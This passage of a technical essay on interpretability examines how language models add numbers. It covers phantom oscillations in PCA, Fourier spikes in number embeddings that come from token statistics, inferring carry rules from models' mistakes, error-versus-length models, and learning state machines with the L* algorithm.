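The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* demonstrates the effect with simulated random walks. In five dimensions, the plot of the first two components still looks random, but in 500 dimensions it is a smooth curve that seems to have a direction. Each transformer layer adds an update to the residual stream, so even if the updates were unrelated, a plot of the hidden state from layer to layer could show one component that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades.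 According to the post, researchers have interpreted such curves as two separate behaviours of the network. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) similarly warns that a turning point in a plot of a model's development during training needs support from some other measurement.

### Phantom oscillations

Population geneticists ran into this problem years earlier. They plotted principal components of genetic data on maps, where peaks and gradients looked like traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that such patterns appear whenever genetic similarity decreases with geographic distance. The maps were therefore poor evidence for the migrations, though the result didn't disprove them. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post about their paper, notes the same patterns in greenish warblers, a species known for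 its ring of neighbouring populations. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) introduced a version of PCA that corrects for the similarity of neighbouring populations.

Shinn (2023) gave the effect its current name in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, a paper about neuroscience data. Recordings that do not oscillate can still have oscillating principal components, either because they are smooth in time or space or because the same signal is shifted slightly from one recording to the next. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a small example of shifts. If neuron i responds with strength aᵢ to a single bump z(t), but with a small time shift τᵢ, its response is approximately

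aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

Although there is only one signal, PCA then finds a second component shaped like the slope of the bump, rising above zero and then falling below it. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that very different data sets can have similar principal components, so a plot of them could have many causes.

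### Which controls help

**Shuffled labels.** Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to shuffled numbers and found that patching it into GPT-J had no effect. This shows that the fit depends on the order of the numbers, but it can't separate periodicity from smoothness, because shuffling removes both. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* makes the same point about studies of human attention. Comparing data with a shuffled version tests whether they have any structure in time, so a random walk would pass even though it has no rhythm.

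A better comparison uses surrogate data, which are artificial vectors that are as smooth as the real ones but have no built-in period. For the numbers 0 to 99, a random walk gives waves with periods of about 200, 100, 67 and 50. Smoothness alone could therefore produce the period of 100 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, but not the periods of 2, 5 and 10.

The choice and order of the frequencies are also informative, more so than the presence of circles. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component and that slower waves explain more variance. It argues that the embeddings of networks trained on modular addition look different. For example, Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention model mainly used k = 17, 3 and 44. The ring derivation allows these frequencies too, since it only requires that similarity depend on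 the difference between two numbers. But if neighbouring numbers had resembled each other, k = 1 would have been the strongest.

Fitting a curve to some of the numbers and testing it on the rest guards against a formula flexible enough to fit anything. It does little to rule out a spurious slow wave, because a held-out number still lies close to its neighbours on the curve. The test is more useful for short periods. With a period of 10, for example, the fit has to predict the position of 47 from numbers such as 37 and 57.

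**Interventions.** None of these comparisons shows whether later layers use a pattern. Finding out requires patching and ablation like those researchers used to test the helix in GPT-J.

### Months on a circle, from word counts

In a language model, the similarities that PCA turns into waves may come directly from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied this in word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. These models have no layers that could calculate with months. The similarity of two word vectors approximates

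log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur close together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. In Wikipedia, this quantity depends mostly on how many months apart two months are. By the ring derivation, the months must lie on a circle.

Karkada and colleagues also predicted how strong each wave should be. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially, the variance of the wave with k cycles per year is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + (πσk)²), where σ is the distance, in half-years, over which co-occurrence falls off. The slowest wave is therefore the strongest, which is why the first two components show a plain circle. Historical years form an open curve because they have a beginning and an end in the data. The predicted shapes closely matched both the word embeddings and the hidden states of a large language model.

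Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, the obvious source of the circle, from a table for 25,000 words and calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months, without the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the time of year affecting a large part of the vocabulary. "Ski", for example, appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

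### Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 without a model

Numbers in text have their own pattern. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency in the embeddings of number tokens, usually those for 0 to 999. They found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText.

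They then repeated the analysis without a model, by counting how often each number token occurs in a training corpus and taking the Fourier transform of the counts. It had the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers more often. If the counts jump at every multiple of 10, their Fourier transform has peaks at period 10 and at its harmonics, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Four of these five periods are the ones Zhou and colleagues had found in GPT-2-XL's scores for possible answers.

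Fu and colleagues tested whether a spike means that a model has organised numbers by their last digit. They trained a transformer and two recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running memory, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The recurrent networks were Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design from 1997. Each of the three models had about 300 million parameters or somewhat fewer. The researchers then used a linear probe to predict n mod 2 and n mod 10 from the embedding of each number n. In the scores below, 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect prediction.

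| Source of the numbers' vectors | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | n mod 2 | n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Token counts alone | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A score of 85 for n mod 10 means the probe got about 87 percent of last digits right. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, yet the probe could not read the last digit from it at all. The cause seems to be the LSTM's design rather than its size, since a version with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous layer's output as in a transformer, raised the score for n mod 10 to 39.

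### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the gap. Suppose we sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit and average the vectors in each group. The total power at period 10 and its harmonics, divided by the number of vectors, equals the average squared distance of these ten averages from the overall average. It therefore measures how far apart the group averages are, but not how widely the vectors within each group are scattered.

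If this power is zero, the ten averages coincide, and a probe trained by logistic regression, as theirs was, learns nothing. The power is therefore necessary for such a probe, but the theorem says it is necessary for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a cut-off at zero still sorts four of the six numbers correctly.

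The more important half of the theorem is that the power is not sufficient, however large it is. The proof places each number on a line at

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋.

For the numbers 0 to 999, let T = 10 and A = 5. The formula multiplies the last digit by 5 and adds B for every whole ten. If B = 0.03, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit, and a probe can read the digit perfectly. If B = 1, the number 47 lies at 5 × 7 + 4 = 39, and so do 96, 145, 194, 243, 292, 341 and 390. These eight numbers all have different last digits. The 1,000 numbers share 145 positions, and a probe can be right about at most one number at each position, so it gets at most 14.5 percent right. The power at period 10 is the same for both values of B, and with B = 1 it is about 2,500 times that of neighbouring frequencies.

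The LSTM has a similar problem, even though its vectors have many dimensions. The vectors for numbers with the same last digit vary so much along the directions of the periodic signal that the groups for different digits overlap.

### What the model has to learn from the text

Fu and colleagues next altered the training text to find out what makes last digits readable. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number token with a random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens. Each number stayed as common as before but no longer had any connection with the words or numbers around it. The transformer trained on this text had nearly the same spikes as the original, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Milder changes had intermediate effects.

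| Training text | Score for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers within view of one another | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number in view at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | Chance |

The spikes remained after all of these changes. Token frequencies alone are enough to produce them, whereas a readable last digit depends on the contexts in which numbers appear in text.

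Training on arithmetic can also produce both the peaks and the high scores. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the embeddings developed sharp peaks and nearly perfect scores for n mod 2, 5 and 10. Each token held three digits, so every answer token was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. When the sums were below 1,000, each number was a single token and the task had no such modular step. The peaks then differed from run to run, and the scores stayed near chance. This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that a model with GPT-2-XL's architecture, trained from random weights on single-token addition, did not develop the usual peaks.

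The results also depended on the number base. Training on six-digit sums in base 15 made n mod 3, 5 and 15 readable, while training in base 16 produced peaks at arbitrary frequencies and left the scores at chance.

### From where a feature comes to what it does

These results weaken any argument that infers a method of addition from a spike or a circle alone. Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. But both groups also removed particular waves and measured how much worse the answers became, and that evidence doesn't depend on how the waves arose.

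The LSTM's failure also does not carry over to the language models in the previous section. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, probes scored at least 98 for n mod 2, 5 and 10, so they can clearly read the last digit. But a model with a separate direction for each of the ten digits would score just as well, so a high score does not show that the digits lie on a dial.

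A feature that comes from text statistics may still be useful for arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a much smaller model than GPT-2-XL, on addition. It reached perfect accuracy when it started from pretrained number embeddings, but only about 54 percent without them. Fu and colleagues found that their original transformer learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because random numbers would also have kept that transformer from learning almost anything else about numbers.

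A model can also have such a feature without using it. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that it answers "six months after August" by first computing the sum 14 (8 + 6), using circular features suited to base 10. Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, expect models to exploit the geometry they inherit from text.

Text statistics also complicate the evidence for a helix in a + b at the equals sign, where the model is about to output the sum. If the output layer's vectors for number tokens contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, the hidden state will contain them too, whatever method the model used to compute the answer. The swaps from questions about months largely avoid this problem, because the answers to those questions are not numbers.

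## Inferring the method from which digits come out wrong

None of these problems with circles and projections affects a model's answers. If a model writes 302 for 147 + 255, the mistake has a definite size and position, and nobody had to choose a direction in the hidden states to find it. Mistakes can reveal something about a method because most shortcuts fail on particular sums. The usual procedure has four steps:

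1. State a candidate method exactly enough to carry it out by hand.
2. Work out which sums it must get wrong, how often and by how much.
3. Build test sets that isolate those sums, along with similar sums that the method gets right.
4. Compare the model's answers with the predictions, digit by digit.

Quirke and Barez mapped the attention heads of a small network, then predicted that it would fail on 445 + 555. Pretrained language models come without such a map, so Baeumel and colleagues took their candidate algorithm from a probe.

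### A rule that sees one column

Baeumel and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, sums of two three-digit numbers. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, linear probes could read the tens digit of the answer much better than the units digit. Probe accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24 percent in every layer, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. They concluded that the models ignore the units column at this point.

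A probe score of around 20 percent on the units digit of the sum is compatible with a hidden state that contains everything the model needs from the units column to compute the hundreds digit. The hundreds digit depends on whether the units column produces a carry, not on the units digit itself. If a hidden state recorded this carry perfectly and nothing else about the units, the best a probe could do would be to answer 0 when there is a carry and 9 when there isn't, which is right for 19 of the 100 possible digit pairs.

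The probe did suggest a precise rule, however. For k numbers, let tᵢ again be the sum of the digits in column i. The largest carry that the rule allows for is

c_max = ⌊9k/10⌋,

which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. To estimate the carry into column i, the rule looks only at the next column to the right and considers the smallest and largest carry that could arrive there:

ĉᵢ = ⌊tᵢ₋₁/10⌋ or ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max)/10⌋, each with probability ½.

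The answer digit is then (tᵢ + ĉᵢ) mod 10. For 147 + 293, both possible carries into the hundreds digit are 1 (⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋). For 147 + 255, they are ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1, so the rule picks 3 or 4 at random as the first digit of the answer.

### Five sets of sums

Baeumel and colleagues wrote five test sets of 100 sums each, which cover every way a carry can affect the hundreds digit. The table gives the percentage of hundreds digits that each model got right.

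| Test set | Example | Carry under the rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not sum to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Units carry, but no further | 236 + 125 = 361 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens carry | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens sum to 9, carry arrives | 246 + 155 = 401 | Guess | 77 | 81 |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 = 398 | Guess | 71 | 86 |

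Nearly all the mistakes fall in the two sets where the rule leaves the carry uncertain. This is good evidence that the models compute the carry mainly from the next column. It also rules out a schoolbook method with random errors, which would have spread the mistakes more evenly.

But the scores in those two sets are too high for the rule. A model that doesn't use the units column can't tell the two sets apart. If it predicts a carry with probability p, it will be right with probability p in one set and 1 − p in the other, so the two scores should add up to about 100 percent whatever p is. Mistral's scores add up to 148 percent and Gemma's to 167 percent. With 100 sums per set, chance can't plausibly explain this. We would expect these scores if Mistral computed 48 percent of these carries and guessed the rest, and Gemma computed 67 percent.

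In a later version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues replaced Gemma-7B with two newer models. Gemma-2-2B scored 68 percent on the first set and 75 percent on the second, while Gemma-2-9B scored 94 and 80 percent. The researchers suggest that Gemma-2-9B scored so high on the first set because it tends to write the carry when uncertain. But that tendency would have lowered its score on the second set to about 6 percent, not 80.

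These models therefore seem to get some information from the units column, but not reliably. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found a few attention heads in the middle layers that control the carry, each handling carries of a different length. Such heads could produce this pattern. Longer sums could help to distinguish one-digit lookahead from a longer but limited reach. One-digit lookahead gets half of the cascading carries right however many 9s they pass through, while a model with a longer but limited reach should get worse as the run of 9s grows. The five sets can't show this difference, because in three-digit sums a carry into the hundreds can pass through only one column.

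In the later version, Baeumel and colleagues also test the rule inside Gemma-2-9B. They copied the activity of the neurons that respond to the tens digits from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of 6 rose by 48.8. The tens column therefore has a causal effect on the hundreds digit, as the rule requires. The experiment did not test whether the units column also affects it.

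Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits per token, got at least 99 percent of the hundreds digits right in all five sets, including the cascading carries. Baeumel and colleagues also tested it on six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens, so that it had to output the thousands digit before the last three digits. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when that digit required looking two columns ahead, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where the hundreds digits sum to 9 and a carry arrives from the tens.

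The much larger Llama-3-70B got 79 percent of thousands digits right without carries, 67 percent with a direct carry and 48 percent with a cascading one. The last figure is close to a coin toss, but the model also got 21 to 30 percent of each of the six digits wrong when there was no carry. The six-digit test also lacks a set in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and no carry arrives, so there is no way to check whether the score on that set and the cascading-carry score add up to 100 percent. That comparison was the most revealing one for Mistral and Gemma.

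### The predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues also compared the models with the overall accuracy that the rule predicts. The digits of two numbers can sum to anything from 0 to 18, which is 19 values, and only 9 requires a guess. They calculate

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4 percent.

On 5,000 sums, Mistral got 94.60 percent of the hundreds digits right, or 97.46 percent when the prompt included one solved example. Gemma got 97.12 percent without the example and 98.04 percent with it. Baeumel and colleagues describe this as an almost exact match.

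However, the calculation treats all 19 column sums as equally likely. Only one pair of digits sums to 0, while ten pairs sum to 9, so the rule is right only 95 percent of the time on random digits. The sums in this test were all below 1,000, but if they were otherwise random, that lowers the prediction only to 94.9 percent.

The general formula for up to ten numbers is also simple. For k ≤ 10, c_max equals k − 1. The rule has to guess whenever adding k − 1 to the column sum would take it past the next multiple of 10, which happens if its last digit is 11 − k or more. There are k − 1 such last digits. Adding a random digit to any number makes the last digit of the result random, so all ten are equally likely and the rule guesses with probability (k − 1)/10. Half of the guesses are wrong, which gives

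accuracy = 1 − (k − 1)/20.

With the corrected figure, three of the four measurements are 2 to 3 percentage points above the prediction, well beyond the statistical uncertainty of about 0.3 points for 5,000 sums. A better guess would not close the gap either. No carry is the more common outcome for two numbers, but a rule that always guessed it would reach only 95.5 percent on random digits, or 96.1 percent on random sums below 1,000. A model needs information from beyond the next column to do better, and the five test sets point to the same conclusion.

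The match at 97.4 percent seems to be a coincidence. In the preprint's calculation, the rule guesses on one sum in 19 and gets half of those wrong, an error rate of 2.6 percent. In the test sets, Mistral got about a quarter of the ambiguous sums wrong. Ambiguous sums make up a tenth of all sums, so the resulting error rate is almost the same. Even this agreement is only approximate, because the test sets used prompts without a solved example, and Mistral's overall score with such prompts was 94.60 percent.

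The later version keeps 97.4 percent and calls the rule an upper bound on what the models can achieve. The abstract that Baeumel and colleagues published with the workshop paper in November 2025 also calls it an upper bound. But the later version reports 98.8 percent for Gemma-2-9B without a solved example and 99.2 percent with one, both above the bound on either calculation.

### More numbers to add

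Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, so more column sums become ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28. The units column can carry up to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, and the rule's choice between them is a guess. With four numbers, the carry is ambiguous for 9 of the 37 possible column sums: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29.

The table compares three predictions for the percentage of hundreds digits that a one-digit lookahead would get right. The first is the preprint's, and the second uses the formula above. The third also assumes random digits, but replaces the coin toss with the more likely carry.

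| Numbers added | Coin toss, all column sums equally likely | Coin toss, random digits | Best guess, random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 95 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 90 | 96.6 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85 | 95.1 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 55 | About 93 |

The last column differs so much from the others because some carries are more likely than others. With four numbers, the carry from the units is 1 or 2 in 91 percent of cases. If the tens digits sum to 27, the carry into the hundreds is 3 only when the carry from the units is 3, which happens about 2 percent of the time. Otherwise it is 2, so a rule that ignores the units and always gives 2 for this sum is right about 98 percent of the time.

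The steep decline that Baeumel and colleagues predict for longer additions therefore comes from the coin toss they added to the rule, not from looking only one column ahead. Mistral and Gemma did get much worse at the first digit as the additions grew longer. When adding 8 to 11 numbers, they did even worse than the coin-toss prediction, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models rarely see such long additions in training. A model that looked one column ahead and had learned how often each carry occurs would have declined very little, so a large part of the drop must have some other cause.

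### Wrong by a digit, not by a little

Mistakes can also provide evidence about a model's method when there is no detailed candidate to test. If a model represented numbers only by their size and added them with some noise, its wrong answers should cluster around the right one. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested this on Llama-3-8B with 5,000 additions of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000. Most of the errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. When they used between four and eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on additions of 20 numbers.

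They also asked Llama-3-8B which of two numbers below 1,000 is larger, using every pair that differs in one digit. Pairs that differ only in the units are at most 9 apart, while pairs that differ only in the hundreds are at least 100 apart, so noise in the model's representation of a number's size should make the units pairs much harder. The error rates were 6 percent for units, 3 percent for tens and 8 percent for hundreds.

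These results are strong evidence against a method that relies on size alone, but they are less useful for telling the remaining methods apart. Levy and Geva compare the errors to misreading a digit, but a carry that is one too low also makes an answer wrong by exactly 10 or 100. GPT-J's answers were also often off by 10, which Kantamneni and Tegmark traced to a wave of period 10 in the logits. The size of an error can sometimes help distinguish methods. One-digit lookahead chooses between two neighbouring values for the carry, one of which is right, so it can shift a digit by one but not by two, and could not turn 833 into 633.

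To check their reading against hidden states, Levy and Geva trained circular probes on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each probe fits a pair of directions in which one digit of a number appears as a point on a circle. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200, recovering all the digits of a number with an average accuracy of 91 percent in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. When they wrote the numbers in base 5 instead of base 10, accuracy fell to 67 and 72 percent, and in the other small bases it was at most 16 percent. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle were right less than 1 percent of the time. That test is severe because 2,000 points on a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, and failing it doesn't mean that the hidden states contain no information about size.

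A further experiment tested whether Llama uses these circles. In "375 + 0 =", moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. The answer matched the prediction exactly in 10 percent of cases for the tens digit and 15 percent for the units and hundreds digits. About half of the answers were close to the prediction, for example with the intended digit changed but off by one. A similar intervention on a linear representation of the number's size succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The digit circles therefore have some effect on the answer, but given the low success rate, Llama may also use other representations of the same number.

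### First mistakes in long sums

Larger models make few mistakes on three-digit sums, so researchers need longer sums to find errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested seven model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy on long numbers fell well below 100 percent for every model, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code.

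Bie and colleagues classified mistakes mainly by how the answer begins. Later digits are hard to interpret because the model writes them after its mistake and may adapt to it. Baeumel and colleagues noticed this adaptation in the later version of their paper. After wrongly starting the answer to 246 + 155 (401) with a 3, a model tended to continue to 391, which is closer to the right answer than 301.

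Two types of mistake accounted for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The first is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance.

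The most common shift was three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models. Bie and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of digits per token. GPT-5's tokens group digits in threes from the left, with any remainder at the end, and the model was more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three. These mistakes suggest that the models match up tokens to decide which digits to add, but do not show how the models add them.

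The second type is a close carry error, in which the first wrong digit is off by one. Either the digit is one too high and the next column's total, including any carry into it, is 9, or the digit is one too low and that total is 10. This looks like the failure that one-digit lookahead predicts, but the definition also covers other errors.

| Digits of next column sum to | Carry into it | Total | One-digit lookahead |
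|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | Guesses |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | Guesses |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | Always right |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Always right |

In long random sums, the last two rows make up 47 percent of the columns with a total of 9 or 10. A high share of close carry errors therefore does not support one-digit lookahead over the alternative that the model computes the total with some noise and errs near the threshold of 10. Sorting the errors by digit sum, excluding the carry, would test this better, because one-digit lookahead would produce no errors in the last two rows.

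Bie and colleagues also found that close carry errors are roughly independent of one another. If a model fails on each close carry with probability p, it should get a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and this formula largely fitted the data. The result describes how often the carry step fails, but any method with an unreliable carry step could produce it.

### Accuracy as a function of length

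A still more indirect approach ignores the digits and considers only how accuracy falls as sums get longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derived a formula for this from the idea that attention never excludes irrelevant tokens completely. Their derivation has three steps:

1. Small attention errors add up over the input and push the model's final vector away from its ideal position.
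2. The largest such error during an answer has q independent components. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation proportional to the length c.
3. The answer is wrong if the length of this error vector exceeds a fixed threshold.

With r for the strength of the noise relative to the threshold, the probability of a correct answer is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. For q = 2 this reduces to

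a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.004, close to the fitted value for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on plain addition, the formula with q = 2 gives nearly 100 percent accuracy for 5-digit numbers, 92 percent for 10 digits, 46 percent for 20 and 14 percent for 40. If each digit instead failed independently, at a rate that also gave 92 percent at 10 digits, accuracy would be lower at 5 digits (96 percent) and higher at 40 (71 percent). Raju and Netrapalli report that an independent failure rate per digit fits their data poorly. This need not contradict Bie and colleagues, who found independence only among close carries.

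Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts in total. On plain addition, it fitted Flash and R1 but failed completely for Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. The derivation assumes that a model uses the same computation at every length, so they suggest that Pro switches between methods.

To test this, Raju and Netrapalli had the models carry out a fixed procedure: split both numbers into lists of digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, carry from left to right along the reversed list, reverse the result and join the digits. The prompt avoided the word "addition" so that it wouldn't trigger a method the models had already learned. With these instructions, they found that all three models followed the formula.

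This fits their explanation, but the instructions changed more than just the method. Most of the mistakes Bie and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments, which writing the digits out as paired lists could prevent. If misalignment depends on length, it could make accuracy erratic even if the model always used the same method. The fitted value of q is also hard to interpret. Raju and Netrapalli take q to be the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, but for Pro with the fixed procedure it was only 0.56, which is less than one direction.

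A good fit is even weaker evidence about the method than a poor one, because the same curve describes list reversal, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and multiplication, which require quite different steps. It also doesn't confirm the details of the derivation, since the fit is equally good on average if the standard deviation grows with the square root of the length instead of the length itself.

### When there are too few mistakes

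All of these inferences depend on the model making mistakes. Most of the two-layer addition models that Quirke and colleagues trained failed on fewer than 10 sums per million, so a test of 5,000 random sums would usually contain no mistakes. Test sets that target a weak point can help, but only if someone has already guessed where it is. A perfect score on a targeted set rules out methods that must fail on it, but doesn't distinguish among the methods that would succeed. For example, Llama-3-8B's perfect score on three-digit cascades rules out one-digit lookahead within a single token.

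Longer sums produce more mistakes to study, but a model may use a different method for them than for short sums. If Raju and Netrapalli are right that Gemini 2.5 Pro does this, its mistakes on 60-digit numbers may reveal little about how it adds 147 and 255.

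## Extracting a state machine by querying the model

An investigator who can choose the inputs can learn from a model's correct answers as well as its mistakes, provided the sums show how each lower column affects the digits above it. From enough such sums, an algorithm can build a complete description of the function the model computes, without anyone first proposing a method the model might use. The description is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for what to write and which state to enter after each input symbol.

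### Addition as a machine with two states

Suppose a machine reads two numbers column by column from the right. Each input symbol is a pair of digits, so there are 100 possible symbols. The carry is all that the machine needs to keep from the columns it has already read, so two states are enough. With t for the column sum, the complete machine is:

| State | Column sum | Digit written | Next state |
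|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0 to 9 | t | No carry |
| No carry | 10 to 18 | t − 10 | Carry |
| Carry | 0 to 8 | t + 1 | No carry |
| Carry | 9 to 18 | t − 9 | Carry |

For 147 + 255, the machine starts in the "no carry" state. It reads the column 7 + 5, writes 2, and switches to "carry". At 4 + 5 it writes 0 and stays in "carry", and at 1 + 2 it writes 4 and switches back to "no carry". A final column of 0 + 0 lets it write any leftover carry.

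Adding k numbers takes k states, one for each carry from 0 to k − 1. If the carry into a column is at most k − 1, the column's total is at most 9k + k − 1 = 10k − 1, so the carry into the next column is also at most k − 1.

### Reading from the left

No such machine can add from the highest digit if it can look only a fixed number of columns ahead. The inputs in 4999 + 5000 = 9999 and 4999 + 5001 = 10000 differ only in the units column, but only the second result has a leading 1. A machine that must decide whether to write this 1 before it reads the units will treat both sums alike and get one of them wrong. Extra states don't help, because the machine has read the same input in both cases. Looking one column further solves this pair but fails on 49999 + 50000 and 49999 + 50001. One-digit lookahead is the simplest rule with this limitation.

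The transformer architecture does not impose this limit, because the model can attend to the whole question before it writes the first digit. But a transformer may still have learned a rule that looks at only a fixed number of columns, and random tests are bad at revealing it. A random column sums to 9 with probability 1/10, so L given columns all sum to 9 with probability 10⁻ᴸ. A model that checks six columns to the right, and treats the carry as zero if all six sum to 9, would get about two in a million random ten-digit sums wrong. A test of 5,000 sums would have less than a 1 percent chance of catching the error.

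Something similar happened with the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned binary addition from numbers of up to 20 bits. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) recounts that the network succeeded on random 2,000-bit numbers, but later tests found that it failed on long carries. Random sums rarely contain long carries. A binary column passes a carry along if its two bits differ, which happens half the time, so the longest run of such columns in a random 2,000-bit sum is typically only about 10.

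### How L* finds the states

The standard algorithm for learning a state machine by asking questions is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It treats two beginnings of an input as the same state unless some continuation, called a distinguishing suffix, leads to different answers. For example, the units columns 7 + 5 and 3 + 4 lead to different states, because a next column of 0 + 0 gives a tens digit of 1 after 7 + 5 (07 + 05 = 12) and 0 after 3 + 4 (03 + 04 = 07). The columns 7 + 5 and 8 + 6 lead to the same state, because no continuation distinguishes them.

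L* uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits one input and records the answer. The name comes from the original setting, where the answer was whether a string belongs to a language, but for addition the answer is a digit. In an equivalence query, the algorithm submits a whole machine and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a counterexample, which is an input on which the machine is wrong.

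A version of L* for machines that write digits could learn addition as follows:

1. Record the units digit for all 100 one-column sums. A machine with a single state, which writes t mod 10 and never carries, fits all of them.
2. Submit this machine as an equivalence query. A possible counterexample is 07 + 05, where the machine writes 02 instead of 12.
3. Use the counterexample to find the suffix 0 + 0, which separates the state after 7 + 5 from the starting state. There are now two states.
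4. From each state, try all 100 possible next columns, followed by 0 + 0. These 200 short sums show which digit each column produces and which state it leads to. None of them requires a third state.
5. Submit the two-state machine. If the model always adds correctly, the reply is yes.

The work L* requires grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. The problem is much harder when the inputs can't be chosen. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that finding the smallest machine that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

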